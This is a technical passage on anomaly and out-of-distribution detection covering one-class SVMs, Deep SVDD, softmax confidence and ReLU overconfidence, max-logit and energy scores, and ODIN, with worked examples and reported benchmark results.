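The points 0, 1 and 3 also show the effect of a badly chosen width $c$ in $e^{-(x-y)^2/c}$. The table uses $\nu=0.5$ throughout, which leaves none of the three training points outside. Suppose 0.5 is a normal new reading and 2 is a fault.

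| Width $c$ | Offset $\rho$ | Score of 0.5 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.333 | about $10^{-11}$ (out) | about $10^{-44}$ (out) |
| 1 | 0.411 | 0.464 (in) | 0.262 (out) |
| 100 | 0.957 | 0.968 (in) | 0.975 (in) |

When the kernel is very narrow, each training point is similar only to itself. All $\ell$ points get the same weight, $1/\ell$, and the same score, and the accepted region shrinks to a tiny neighborhood of each point. The SVM then accepts all the training data but wrongly rejects almost every new in-distribution input.

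When the kernel is very wide, $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/c}$ is close to $1-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/c$. Substituting this into the score gives

$$
s(x)\approx \text{constant}-\frac{\lVert x-m\rVert^2}{c},\qquad m=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i
$$

so the accepted region is a plain ball around a weighted mean of the data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) credits kernels with letting one-class methods fit data with several clusters or curved shapes, and a very wide kernel gives up that benefit. The detector accepts whatever lies in the gaps, as it does with 2 in the table.

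Schölkopf and colleagues showed the effect of a narrower kernel in a two-dimensional example. With $\nu$ kept at 0.5, they cut the width $c$ from 0.5 to 0.1, and the algorithm then treated stray corner points, which had barely affected the boundary before, as a meaningful part of the data. At the narrower width, 65% of the points were support vectors and 38% lay outside the boundary. What counts as contamination therefore depends on both the kernel width and $\nu$.

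Normal data held back from training can reveal a kernel that is too narrow, because the detector rejects them, but not one that is too wide. In the table, the normal reading 0.5 rules out $c=0.01$, but only the fault at 2 distinguishes $c=1$ from $c=100$. A designer without outliers could choose the narrowest width that keeps false alarms on held-back data near the target. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the detector will catch the faults that matter. The designer could also choose the width that gives held-back data the highest likelihood under a density estimate, but density estimation is the harder problem that the one-class SVM was meant to avoid.

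A third option is to scatter artificial outliers at random over the input space and pick the width that best separates them from the data. This works reasonably well in two dimensions. It works less well for images, because random points look like television static, which a model can reject even with a badly chosen width.

Researchers who compare methods often use real outliers to get around this difficulty. Ruff and colleagues tried ten widths for their one-class SVM and kept the one that did best on a labelled tenth of the test images. They acknowledge that this gave the one-class SVM a small supervised advantage. A designer who has no outliers should expect somewhat worse results than such comparisons suggest.

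### What the boundary converges to

The ν-property concerns only the share of training points outside the region, and many regions contain the same share of the data. Ideally, the method would find the smallest. For a distribution with density $p$, that region is a level set, the set of all inputs where the density is at least some value $\mu$. It was not known whether the one-class SVM converges to this set until Vert and Vert (2006) resolved the question for the Gaussian kernel in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*.

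They rescale the score so that the boundary lies at 1 and write the problem as

$$
\min_f\ \ \frac1\ell\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\max\bigl(0,\,1-f(x_i)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2
$$

Here $\lambda$ plays the role of $\nu$ and stays fixed as the data grow. The kernel width instead shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate. With enough data, the average becomes an integral weighted by $p(x)$, and with a narrow enough kernel (suitably normalised), $\lVert f\rVert^2$ becomes the integral of $f(x)^2$. The problem then splits into a separate one at each input: choose the value $a$ that minimises $p(x)(1-a)+\lambda a^2$ for $a$ up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=p(x)/2\lambda$, so

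$$
f(x)\ \to\ \min\left(\frac{p(x)}{2\lambda},\ 1\right)
$$

The score thus converges to the density, cut off at $2\lambda$. Vert and Vert conclude that thresholding the score recovers the density's level set at any level $\mu$ below $2\lambda$. Above $2\lambda$, the score is flat and contains no information about the density. The tail is the part of the density that matters for detecting outliers, and *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) reports that the score approximates the density there but can be very bad elsewhere.

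The SVM's built-in boundary, $f(x)=1$, corresponds to $\mu=2\lambda$, just outside the range that the theorem covers. In the limit, $f$ equals 1 throughout the accepted region, so tiny errors in $f$ can change whether a point is accepted. The theorem therefore supports using a threshold somewhat below 1 better than it supports using the built-in one.

The theorem also doesn't help in choosing a kernel width for images. One choice that satisfies it shrinks the width, measured as a distance, in proportion to $\ell^{-1/(4d)}$, where $d$ is the number of input components. For postal digits with 256 pixels, going from one training image to a million would narrow the kernel by only about 1.3%. Vert and Vert's error bounds also weaken quickly as the dimension rises. In a favourable case, halving their bound takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about $2^{386}$ times as much in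 256 dimensions.

Even a perfectly recovered level set is the best possible region only if outliers are spread evenly over the input space, which real outliers seldom are.

### Distances between images

In a black image of 16 × 16 pixels with a white vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line one column to the right changes 32 pixels, because 16 turn black and 16 turn white. Erasing the line changes only 16. Under the Gaussian kernel, a blank image is therefore more similar to the original than the shifted image is. A person would say the shifted image is more similar, and a detector for missing lines would need to treat it that way too.

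A second problem is that high dimension makes the distances between images more similar. The squared distance between two images is a sum over pixels. If the $d$ pixels varied independently, this sum would grow in proportion to $d$ but its spread only in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so for large $d$ all pairs of images would be at nearly the same distance. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

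Ruff and colleagues tested a one-class SVM that compared images by pixel distances, training it on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and using the other nine classes as outliers. They first normalised contrast and compressed the pixels to the directions that held 95% of the variance. The AUROC was 50.0%, which is chance, with birds as the normal class, but 75.9% with trucks and 74.7% with frogs. Most of the truck pictures divide horizontally into street and sky, and the frog pictures have similar overall colours, so the detector probably relied on layout and colour and would have accepted many other things on a road.

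### Deep SVDD

Instead of choosing a kernel, Ruff and colleagues train a neural network to produce the features. Their method, Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), takes the enclosing ball of Tax and Duin and replaces the fixed feature map with a network $\phi(x;W)$, where $W$ stands for the network's weights. The simpler of its two versions solves

$$
\min_W\ \ \frac1\ell\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-a\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_m\lVert W_m\rVert^2
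$$

The first term pulls the outputs for the training data towards a centre $a$, and the second, ordinary weight decay, keeps the weights of each layer $m$ small. After training, the distance between $a$ and the output for an input measures how unfamiliar that input is. The hope is that the network can bring all normal images close to $a$ only by extracting the features they share, so that an image without those features ends up farther away.

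The other version keeps an explicit radius $R$ and penalises only the points outside it:

$$
\min_{R,\,W}\ \ R^2+\frac{1}{\nu\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert\phi(x_i;W)-a\rVert^2-R^2\bigr)+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_m\lVert W_m\rVert^2
$$

Training alternates between the weights and the radius. The ν-property carries over, by the same argument as for the offset $\rho$.

Both versions have a serious flaw. A network that ignores its input and always outputs $a$ makes every distance zero, and apart from weight decay no solution can do better. It is also useless, since an outlier lands on $a$ too. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and they prove that a network can reach it in three ways:

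- If training may also move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero. Every input then produces the same output, and the centre moves there.
- If a layer adds a bias, a constant that does not depend on the input, the network can zero that layer's weights and use the bias to produce $a$.
- If a unit's activation function levels off at a non-zero value, as the sigmoid does at 1, a large weight can push the unit to that value for every training input. Its constant output then acts as a bias for the next layer.

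The designer therefore fixes the centre before training, away from the output of the all-zero network, and removes every bias. The units use activation functions with no upper limit, such as ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged. Ruff and colleagues set the centre to the mean output of the untrained network on some training data, which also made training faster and more stable. They took the starting weights from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them.

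These rules prevent the known ways a network can produce a constant output. But the network can still discard the features that would distinguish an outlier, because the objective has no term for keeping them. A network trained on dogs could learn to discard everything except fur texture and still score well in training.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ruff and colleagues trained on one digit at a time and treated the other nine as outliers. Averaged over the ten digits, the simpler version of Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 94.8%, against 91.3% for the one-class SVM. The largest gain was on the digit 5, from 77.1% to 88.5%. On CIFAR-10 the two methods tied at 64.8%, with Deep SVDD better on dogs and horses and the SVM better on frogs and deer. The SVM had the advantage of a tuned kernel width, but a tie with a detector that worked mostly on colour and layout was still a modest result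 for features learned from the data. These 2018 results made Deep SVDD a standard point of comparison.

*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two additions to the objective that relax the design rules, allowing biases and bounded activations again. One injects noise through an extra classification loss, and the other penalises the network when its outputs within a training batch vary too little. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that pulling points towards the centre does not make them fill the ball evenly, so large parts of it may stay empty, and an outlier that lands there passes as normal. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first weakness of the original method, followed by the use of rules of thumb, instead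 of the optimisation, to set the centre and radius.

### One-class SVMs on pretrained features

A designer can avoid collapse by using a network already trained on a large general dataset and not training it further. The network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an ordinary one-class SVM draws its boundary around the embeddings of the normal data. Because the network's weights stay fixed, its outputs can't shrink to a point. The method's success depends on whether inputs that differ in relevant ways have embeddings that are far apart.

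Xiao and Fan (2025, revised August 2026) tested this on text in *Text-ADBench*. They built twelve tasks from news, film reviews, emails, phone messages, paper abstracts and encyclopedia entries. In each task, some categories were normal and others were outliers. They combined ten detectors with 33 kinds of embedding, most of them from large language models. For each of five detectors, the table gives two average AUROCs over the twelve tasks, one averaged over all embeddings and the other using the best embedding for each task.

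| Detector | All embeddings | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the third-nearest training text | 77.7% | 90.7% |
| One-class SVM | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Local outlier factor (density relative to neighbours) | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Deep SVDD | 70.1% | 85.0% |

Xiao and Fan conclude that deep detectors have no advantage over simple ones on embeddings from language models. The right-hand column supports this conclusion, with the one-class SVM within about a point of the best method. But choosing the best embedding for each task requires labelled outliers, which someone building a one-class detector doesn't have. Averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder leads and the SVM is about four points behind it. Deep SVDD trails the SVM in both columns, so in these tests training a further network to pull good features towards a centre made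 detection worse.

The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice among the top four detectors. With GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the SVM averaged 68.6%. Even modern embeddings failed when they did not capture the relevant difference. When positive film reviews were treated as normal and negative ones as outliers, the SVM averaged 49.5% on one collection, no better than guessing. Positive and negative reviews discuss the same subjects in much the same words, and the embeddings probably reflect subject more than opinion.

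On the same reviews, Xiao and Fan also gave a small, older language model (Mistral-7B) some normal texts and asked it to score new ones. It reached 73.1%, against 54.7% for nearest-neighbour distance on embeddings from a model of the same family. Over all twelve tasks, the distances did better, with 79.2% against 55.9% for the prompted model. Today's models are far stronger, so the first comparison is more informative. On those reviews, the prompted model could recognise a difference that the embedding distances barely reflected.

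Cao and colleagues found a similar divide. Many combinations of embedding and detector exceeded 80% on spam, which often contains odd spellings and web addresses. Few exceeded 60% on hate speech and offensive language, because those messages lay scattered among the normal ones. Cao and colleagues also ran every detector at its default settings, as a designer with no outliers for tuning might, and found that nearest-neighbour methods were more robust than the other detectors, including the one-class SVM.

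*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) adds a step between the network and the SVM for images. Ganguly and colleagues suspect that earlier detectors based on generative models failed on near outliers because those models focused on pixels instead of content, so they take embeddings from three pretrained image networks and summarise each image by four measures of its position relative to its neighbours. One measure records whether the image lies as close to some reference image as that reference image's own near neighbours do. They then fit a one-class SVM, or one of two density estimators, to these summaries. The summaries have few dimensions, each with a clear meaning, so the SVM's assumptions are easier to meet. Ganguly and colleagues report better results than earlier unsupervised detectors. However, two of the four measures use distances between test images, so the method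 as defined needs a batch of test images and can't judge a single one.

The one-class SVM is still competitive when a good embedding already exists and the designer has thousands of normal examples instead of millions. Its training time grows at least with the square of the number of examples, while Deep SVDD's grows linearly. The closest alternative is nearest-neighbour distance, which did slightly better in the tests on text and has no kernel width to choose, but requires storing the whole training set. The SVM stores only its support vectors, which can matter on a small device that checks each reading as it arrives.

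## Softmax confidence as a detector, and why it fails far from the data

Using a one-class SVM on top of an embedding means fitting and storing a second model. If the network is already a classifier, its confidence can serve as the score instead. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this in the paper that, according to Salehi and colleagues, coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". The detector accepts an input if its softmax score, the largest class probability, reaches the threshold.

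The method needs no retraining and no outlier examples, and the threshold is its only setting. It relies on the classifier spreading its probability over several classes when an input is unfamiliar. Ordinary training does not enforce this, but Hendrycks and Gimpel observed it as a tendency in trained networks. They offered the score as a baseline for later methods.

They tested it on images, text and speech. Some of their results:

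| Classifier's training data | Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Scenes | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Scenes | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 85% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 75% |
| Newspaper text (tagging parts of speech) | Tweets | 80% |
| Newspaper text (tagging parts of speech) | Weblogs | 61% |
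| Clean speech | Speech with background noise | 98–100% |

Weblogs are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are, and the tagger's average confidence on them was 93%.

The speech result depended on the network. Background noise more than doubled the first speech recogniser's errors and lowered its confidence. A second network's error rate was only slightly higher on distorted speech (30.4%) than on clean speech (29.7%), and its AUROC was only 75% with airport noise and 68% with restaurant noise. The softmax score therefore detects a change mainly when the change makes labelling harder. Hendrycks and Gimpel then added a module trained to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones. This raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, even though the test noises differed from the distortions used in training.

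### Why confidence tends to 1 along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose units use ReLU, the function $\max(0,t)$. They proved that, under a mild condition, such a network always has high confidence on some inputs that look nothing like the training data. For almost any input $x$, the network's confidence in one of its classes tends to 1 as $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$.

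The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, and ReLU then sets the negative results to zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, ReLU multiplies each result by 1 or 0, so the network reduces to $f(x)=Vx+a$. The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex region with flat sides. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

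As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards from the origin along a ray. It cannot leave a region and later return, because each region is convex and so contains every point between any two of its points. It therefore enters each region at most once. Since there are finitely many regions, it must reach one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. Let $m$ be the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$. Its probability is

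$$
p_m(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne m}e^{-\alpha(v_m-v_k)\cdot x\,+\,a_k-a_m}}
$$

Every exponent in the sum tends to minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The mild condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical within a region. Two classes can then tie for the largest slope only if $x$ lies on a particular hyperplane, so the theorem covers "almost any" input. The condition can fail. For example, a network with logits $\max(0,1-x)$ and 0 outputs two zeros for every $x$ above 1, and its confidence stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

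For a numerical case, suppose the logits in the outermost region are $2x$ and $x$. The confidence is

$$
\frac{e^{2x}}{e^{2x}+e^{x}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}
$$

| $x$ | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 10 and 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 20 and 10 | 0.99995 |

If the training inputs lie between 0 and 2, the input 10 gets a higher confidence score than all of them, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects all the training data. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only makes confidence approach 1 farther from the data. With a temperature of 5, it reaches 0.99995 at $x=50$. Without temperature scaling, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 beyond about $x=17$, so the score can no longer rank inputs there.

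Hein and colleagues also analysed networks whose logits are weighted sums of Gaussian kernels centred on the training points. Far from the data every kernel value is close to 0, as in the one-class SVM, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, keeps the logits bounded, so the theorem does not apply to networks that use it. But bounded logits can still be far apart, and with two classes a gap of 10 between them gives a confidence of 0.99995.

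### Images cannot go arbitrarily far

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so it does not directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. To see what happens with images, they scaled up random noise until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range, and more than 98% still received a confidence above 95%. The construction in the proof can therefore produce valid images that the detector wrongly accepts, although the proof doesn't guarantee it.

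Whether such images matter in practice is disputed. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that scaling up the input values is an obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions but a strange way to make one from an image, and they question whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as out-of-distribution at all. They also point out that softmax confidence reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99% on common image tests, which suggests that it carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar.

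Their explanation starts from the last layer, where the logit of class $i$ is the dot product of a weight vector $w_i$ and the features $z$ (leaving out the constant term):

$$
w_i\cdot z=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_i
$$

Training makes the features respond to properties that distinguish the known classes. An out-of-distribution image usually has few of these properties, so $\lVert z\rVert$ is small, or combines them in an unusual way, so that $z$ does not point toward any class. In both cases the logits tend to be closer together and the confidence lower. To check this, Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white 9 × 9-pixel patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all contained noisy traces of digits.

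They also estimated how much each kind of failure lowers AUROC. For ordinary networks trained on five small image datasets, a softmax-based score had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a density estimate on the same final-layer features raised it to 92.6%. They attribute this 4.2-point gain to avoiding two problems: high-confidence extrapolation and ambiguous training images that themselves receive low confidence. They attribute the 7.4 points still missing from a perfect score to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of familiar ones. That split assumes that the density estimate is nearly perfect, so some of the 7.4 points may have other causes. Still, it suggests that the theorem describes the smaller problem for ordinary photographs. The theorem matters more for inputs without natural limits, such as a sensor reading in the wrong units.

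### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues proposed to train the classifier on noise as well as on real images. With $z$ for a noise image, the training loss is

$$
\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_k\log p_k(z)\Bigr]
$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when all $K$ classes have probability $1/K$, so it pushes the network towards equal probabilities on noise. In a stronger version, the training procedure first changes each pixel of the noise image by up to 0.3 in whatever way raises the confidence most, and then penalises the confidence on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10:

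| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. After training on plain noise, the network was still almost fully confident on slightly altered noise. The stronger version fixed this without raising the classification error. It also helped with house numbers, which the network had not seen in training, but made no difference for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. The network still uses ReLU, so it remains overconfident far from the data. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose only from 8.1 to 45.3.

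A guarantee requires a change to the model itself. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one density $q_{\text{in}}$ to the training data and another, $q_{\text{out}}$, to a large collection of miscellaneous images. They then mix the classifier's probabilities with equal ones. With equal weight on the two densities, the result is

$$
p(y\mid x)=\frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_y(x)+q_{\text{out}}(x)\,\frac1K}{q_{\text{in}}(x)+q_{\text{out}}(x)}
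$$

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and every Gaussian in $q_{\text{out}}$ must be wider than every one in $q_{\text{in}}$. The wider Gaussians decay more slowly, so the predicted class probabilities approach equal far from the data. In the example with logits $2x$ and $x$, suppose $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are single Gaussians centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. At $x=10$, $q_{\text{out}}$ is about $10^{16}$ times as large as $q_{\text{in}}$, and the confidence drops from 0.99995 to 0.5.

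Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for outliers instead of fitting densities. The logit of an ordinary extra class grows in proportion to distance, as the other logits do, and may stay smaller than theirs. They therefore compute the extra logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights, so that it eventually becomes the largest. In the example, the extra logit could be $0.5x^2-3$. At $x=1$ it is −2.5, and the extra class gets less than 1% of the probability. At $x=10$ it is 47, compared with 20 and 10 for the real classes, and the extra class gets practically all the probability.

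They tested this on noise scaled up 10,000 times and on noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The FPR95 was 0% for all five training datasets, compared with at least 99.4% for ordinary networks. On more realistic outliers, the average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 fell from 51.1% to 6.0%, but an ordinary extra class trained on the same 300,000 miscellaneous images reached 5.7%. The improvement on realistic outliers seems to come from the extra class and its training images, while the squared features provide the guarantee far from the data.

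Another approach keeps the network and averages its predictions over many plausible values of its weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that even an approximation that takes little compute stops confidence from becoming arbitrarily high. Confidence may still level off at too high a value, a problem they address in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*.

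### Max-logit and energy scores

Two popular alternatives to softmax confidence use the size of the logits, which softmax discards. The max-logit score is the largest logit, $\max_i f_i(x)$. The energy score, signed so that higher values indicate more familiar inputs, is $\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$.

The logit pairs (4, 1) and (−2, −5) have the same softmax score, but their max-logit scores are 4 and −2, and their energy scores are about 4.05 and −1.95. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the max-logit score for classifiers with hundreds of similar classes, where a familiar photograph can have low confidence merely because several labels nearly fit. The score raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% on a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

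In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) note that the logarithm of the softmax score equals the max-logit score minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. In their tests on CIFAR-10, switching from softmax to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the AUROC by only one point.

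Neither score solves the far-away problem. With logits of $2x$ and $x$, the energy score rises from about 4.1 at $x=2$ to 20 at $x=10$. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, but a density must shrink far from the data. Rashid and colleagues also tested networks that had been fine-tuned, using miscellaneous images, to separate familiar and foreign inputs by energy. Those networks accepted every outlier in eight of the ten far-away tests.

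## ODIN: temperature scaling and input perturbation

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", uses the softmax function, unlike the max-logit and energy scores, but changes its input. Liang and colleagues divide the logits by a large number, called the temperature, and shift every pixel of the image very slightly before scoring it. Anyone who can run a trained network and compute its gradients can use the method.

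### The algorithm

With $N$ classes and temperature $T$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$
S_i(x;T)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f_j(x)/T}}
$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order, so the predicted class $\hat y$ is the same at every temperature. For an input $x$, the detector takes five steps:

1. It runs the network on $x$ and finds the predicted class and its probability $S_{\hat y}(x;T)$.
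2. It computes the gradient of $\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)$ with respect to the input. The gradient has one component per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the log-score rises as that value increases.
3. It moves each pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$
\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\bigr)
$$

4. It runs the network again on $\tilde x$ and takes the largest probability at temperature $T$ as the score.
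5. It accepts $x$ if this score is above the threshold.

If the detector accepts the image, the classifier labels the original, unperturbed image, so ODIN never changes a label. ODIN requires two forward passes and one backward pass, while the plain softmax score requires only one forward pass.

Because of the sign function, every pixel value moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.0014 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the change is about a third of one step. Rounding to the nearest step would undo it, but the published *ODIN* code passes the altered image to the network unrounded.

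Liang and colleagues took the idea from a technique for fooling classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced such inputs by moving every pixel in the direction that increases the training loss. For the true class $y$ that loss is $-\log S_y$, so their step is

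$$
x_{\text{adv}}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\log S_y(x;1)\bigr)
$$

The attacker lowers the score of the true label, which the attacker has to know. ODIN needs no label because it raises the score of whichever class the network has already chosen, even if that choice is wrong. The attacker's step is also much larger. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used a step about 35 times the size of ODIN's, relative to the spread of the pixel values. It made a network misclassify 87% of the images, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels.

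### What a high temperature measures

Write $\Delta_i=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_i(x)$ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{\hat y}/T}$ gives

$$
S_{\hat y}(x;T)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne\hat y}e^{-\Delta_i/T}}
$$

If $T$ is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to $1-\Delta_i/T+\Delta_i^2/2T^2$. Let $U_1$ be the average of the $N-1$ gaps and $U_2$ the average of their squares. Then

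$$
S_{\hat y}(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{N-\frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1-\frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}
$$

As $T$ grows, the $U_2$ term becomes negligible beside $U_1$, and the score depends on $U_1$ alone. Liang and colleagues prove the exact result that $T(N-1/S_{\hat y})$ tends to $(N-1)U_1$. At any fixed temperature, this quantity increases with the score, so in the limit ODIN without input perturbation ranks inputs by the average gap between the top logit and the rest.

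For example, a classifier with the classes dog, cat, car and truck might output the logits 12, 11, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a dog, and 6, 3, 3 and 3 for an outlier.

| Temperature | Score of the dog | Score of the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.384 | 0.310 |
| 100 | 0.2638 | 0.2557 |
| 1000 | 0.25138 | 0.25056 |

At $T=1$ the outlier scores higher than the dog, so any threshold that accepts the dog also accepts the outlier. The cat logit is only 1 below the dog logit and adds $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ to the denominator, while car and truck together add about 0.00006. The photograph's resemblance to a cat therefore lowers its ordinary softmax score, while its much lower vehicle logits barely raise it. At $T=1000$ each gap below the top logit affects the score in proportion to its size. The average gap is $(1+10+11)/3\approx7.3$ for the dog and 3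 for the outlier, so the dog scores higher.

The two scores at $T=1000$ differ by less than 0.001, but a threshold of 0.251 separates them. With four classes, every score at this temperature is close to 1/4 and, as Salehi and colleagues point out, is no longer meaningful as a confidence. People also use temperature scaling, with much lower temperatures, to calibrate classifiers so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

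Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in real logits. Their network gave a CIFAR-10 dog a high logit for "dog", a similar one for "cat" and much lower ones for "car" and "truck". An image from another collection also had one large logit, but its remaining logits were close together. Across their data, CIFAR-10 images tended to have a larger $U_1$ than the outliers, which raises their scores, but also a larger $U_2$ than outliers with the same $U_1$, which lowers their scores. Since $U_2$ is divided by $2T$, a high temperature removes this disadvantage. Raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little further difference in their tests.

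Later measurements support the claim about the average gap. *Learning ODIN* (Jevnisek and Avidan, 2022) reports larger gaps for familiar images on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, when it sorted photographs into ImageNet classes.

The formula also shows that changing $T$ never changes how a two-class classifier ranks inputs, because there is only one gap and the score rises with it at every temperature. Like the softmax score, the average gap doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits and can be high far from the data.

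Liang, Hou and colleagues use the average gap itself as the score, without the softmax, and call it LogitGap. They argue that its advantage over the softmax score grows with the temperature. This is hard to reconcile with the limit above, in which the two scores rank inputs identically.

Their experiments with a hundred ImageNet classes give a better reason to avoid very high temperatures. Averaging the logit gaps over all the classes worked less well than using only the highest 20% to 50% of the logits, because the logits of the least likely classes overlapped heavily between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. ODIN at $T=1000$ gives those classes the same weight as the others.

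### What the pixel step adds

Let $g$ be the gradient of the log-score with respect to the input. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the log-score by about $\delta\cdot g$. ODIN's change is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, so each pixel value contributes $\varepsilon|g_j|$, and

$$
\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T)\approx\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1
$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_1$, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. To first order, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value raises the score more.

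At a high temperature the two parts of ODIN combine into one expression. The log-score is then approximately

$$
\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\approx-\log N+\frac{N-1}{NT}\,U_1(x)
$$

so its gradient points the same way as the gradient of $U_1$. The complete method therefore ranks inputs by approximately

$$
U_1(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x U_1(x)\rVert_1
$$

The second term can be large even though each pixel changes very little, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a familiar image and an outlier both have an average gap of 5. For the familiar image, the gap changes at an average rate of 0.2 per unit of each pixel value, so the 1-norm is about 614. For the outlier, the rate is 0.1 and the 1-norm is about 307. With $\varepsilon=0.0014$, the average gap rises to 5.86 for the familiar image but only to 5.43 for the outlier, so a threshold can now separate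 them.

If the outlier had the steeper slope, the same step would make it look more familiar than the in-distribution image. So the step helps only if the 1-norm tends to be larger on in-distribution inputs, which is an empirical assumption about trained networks that the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

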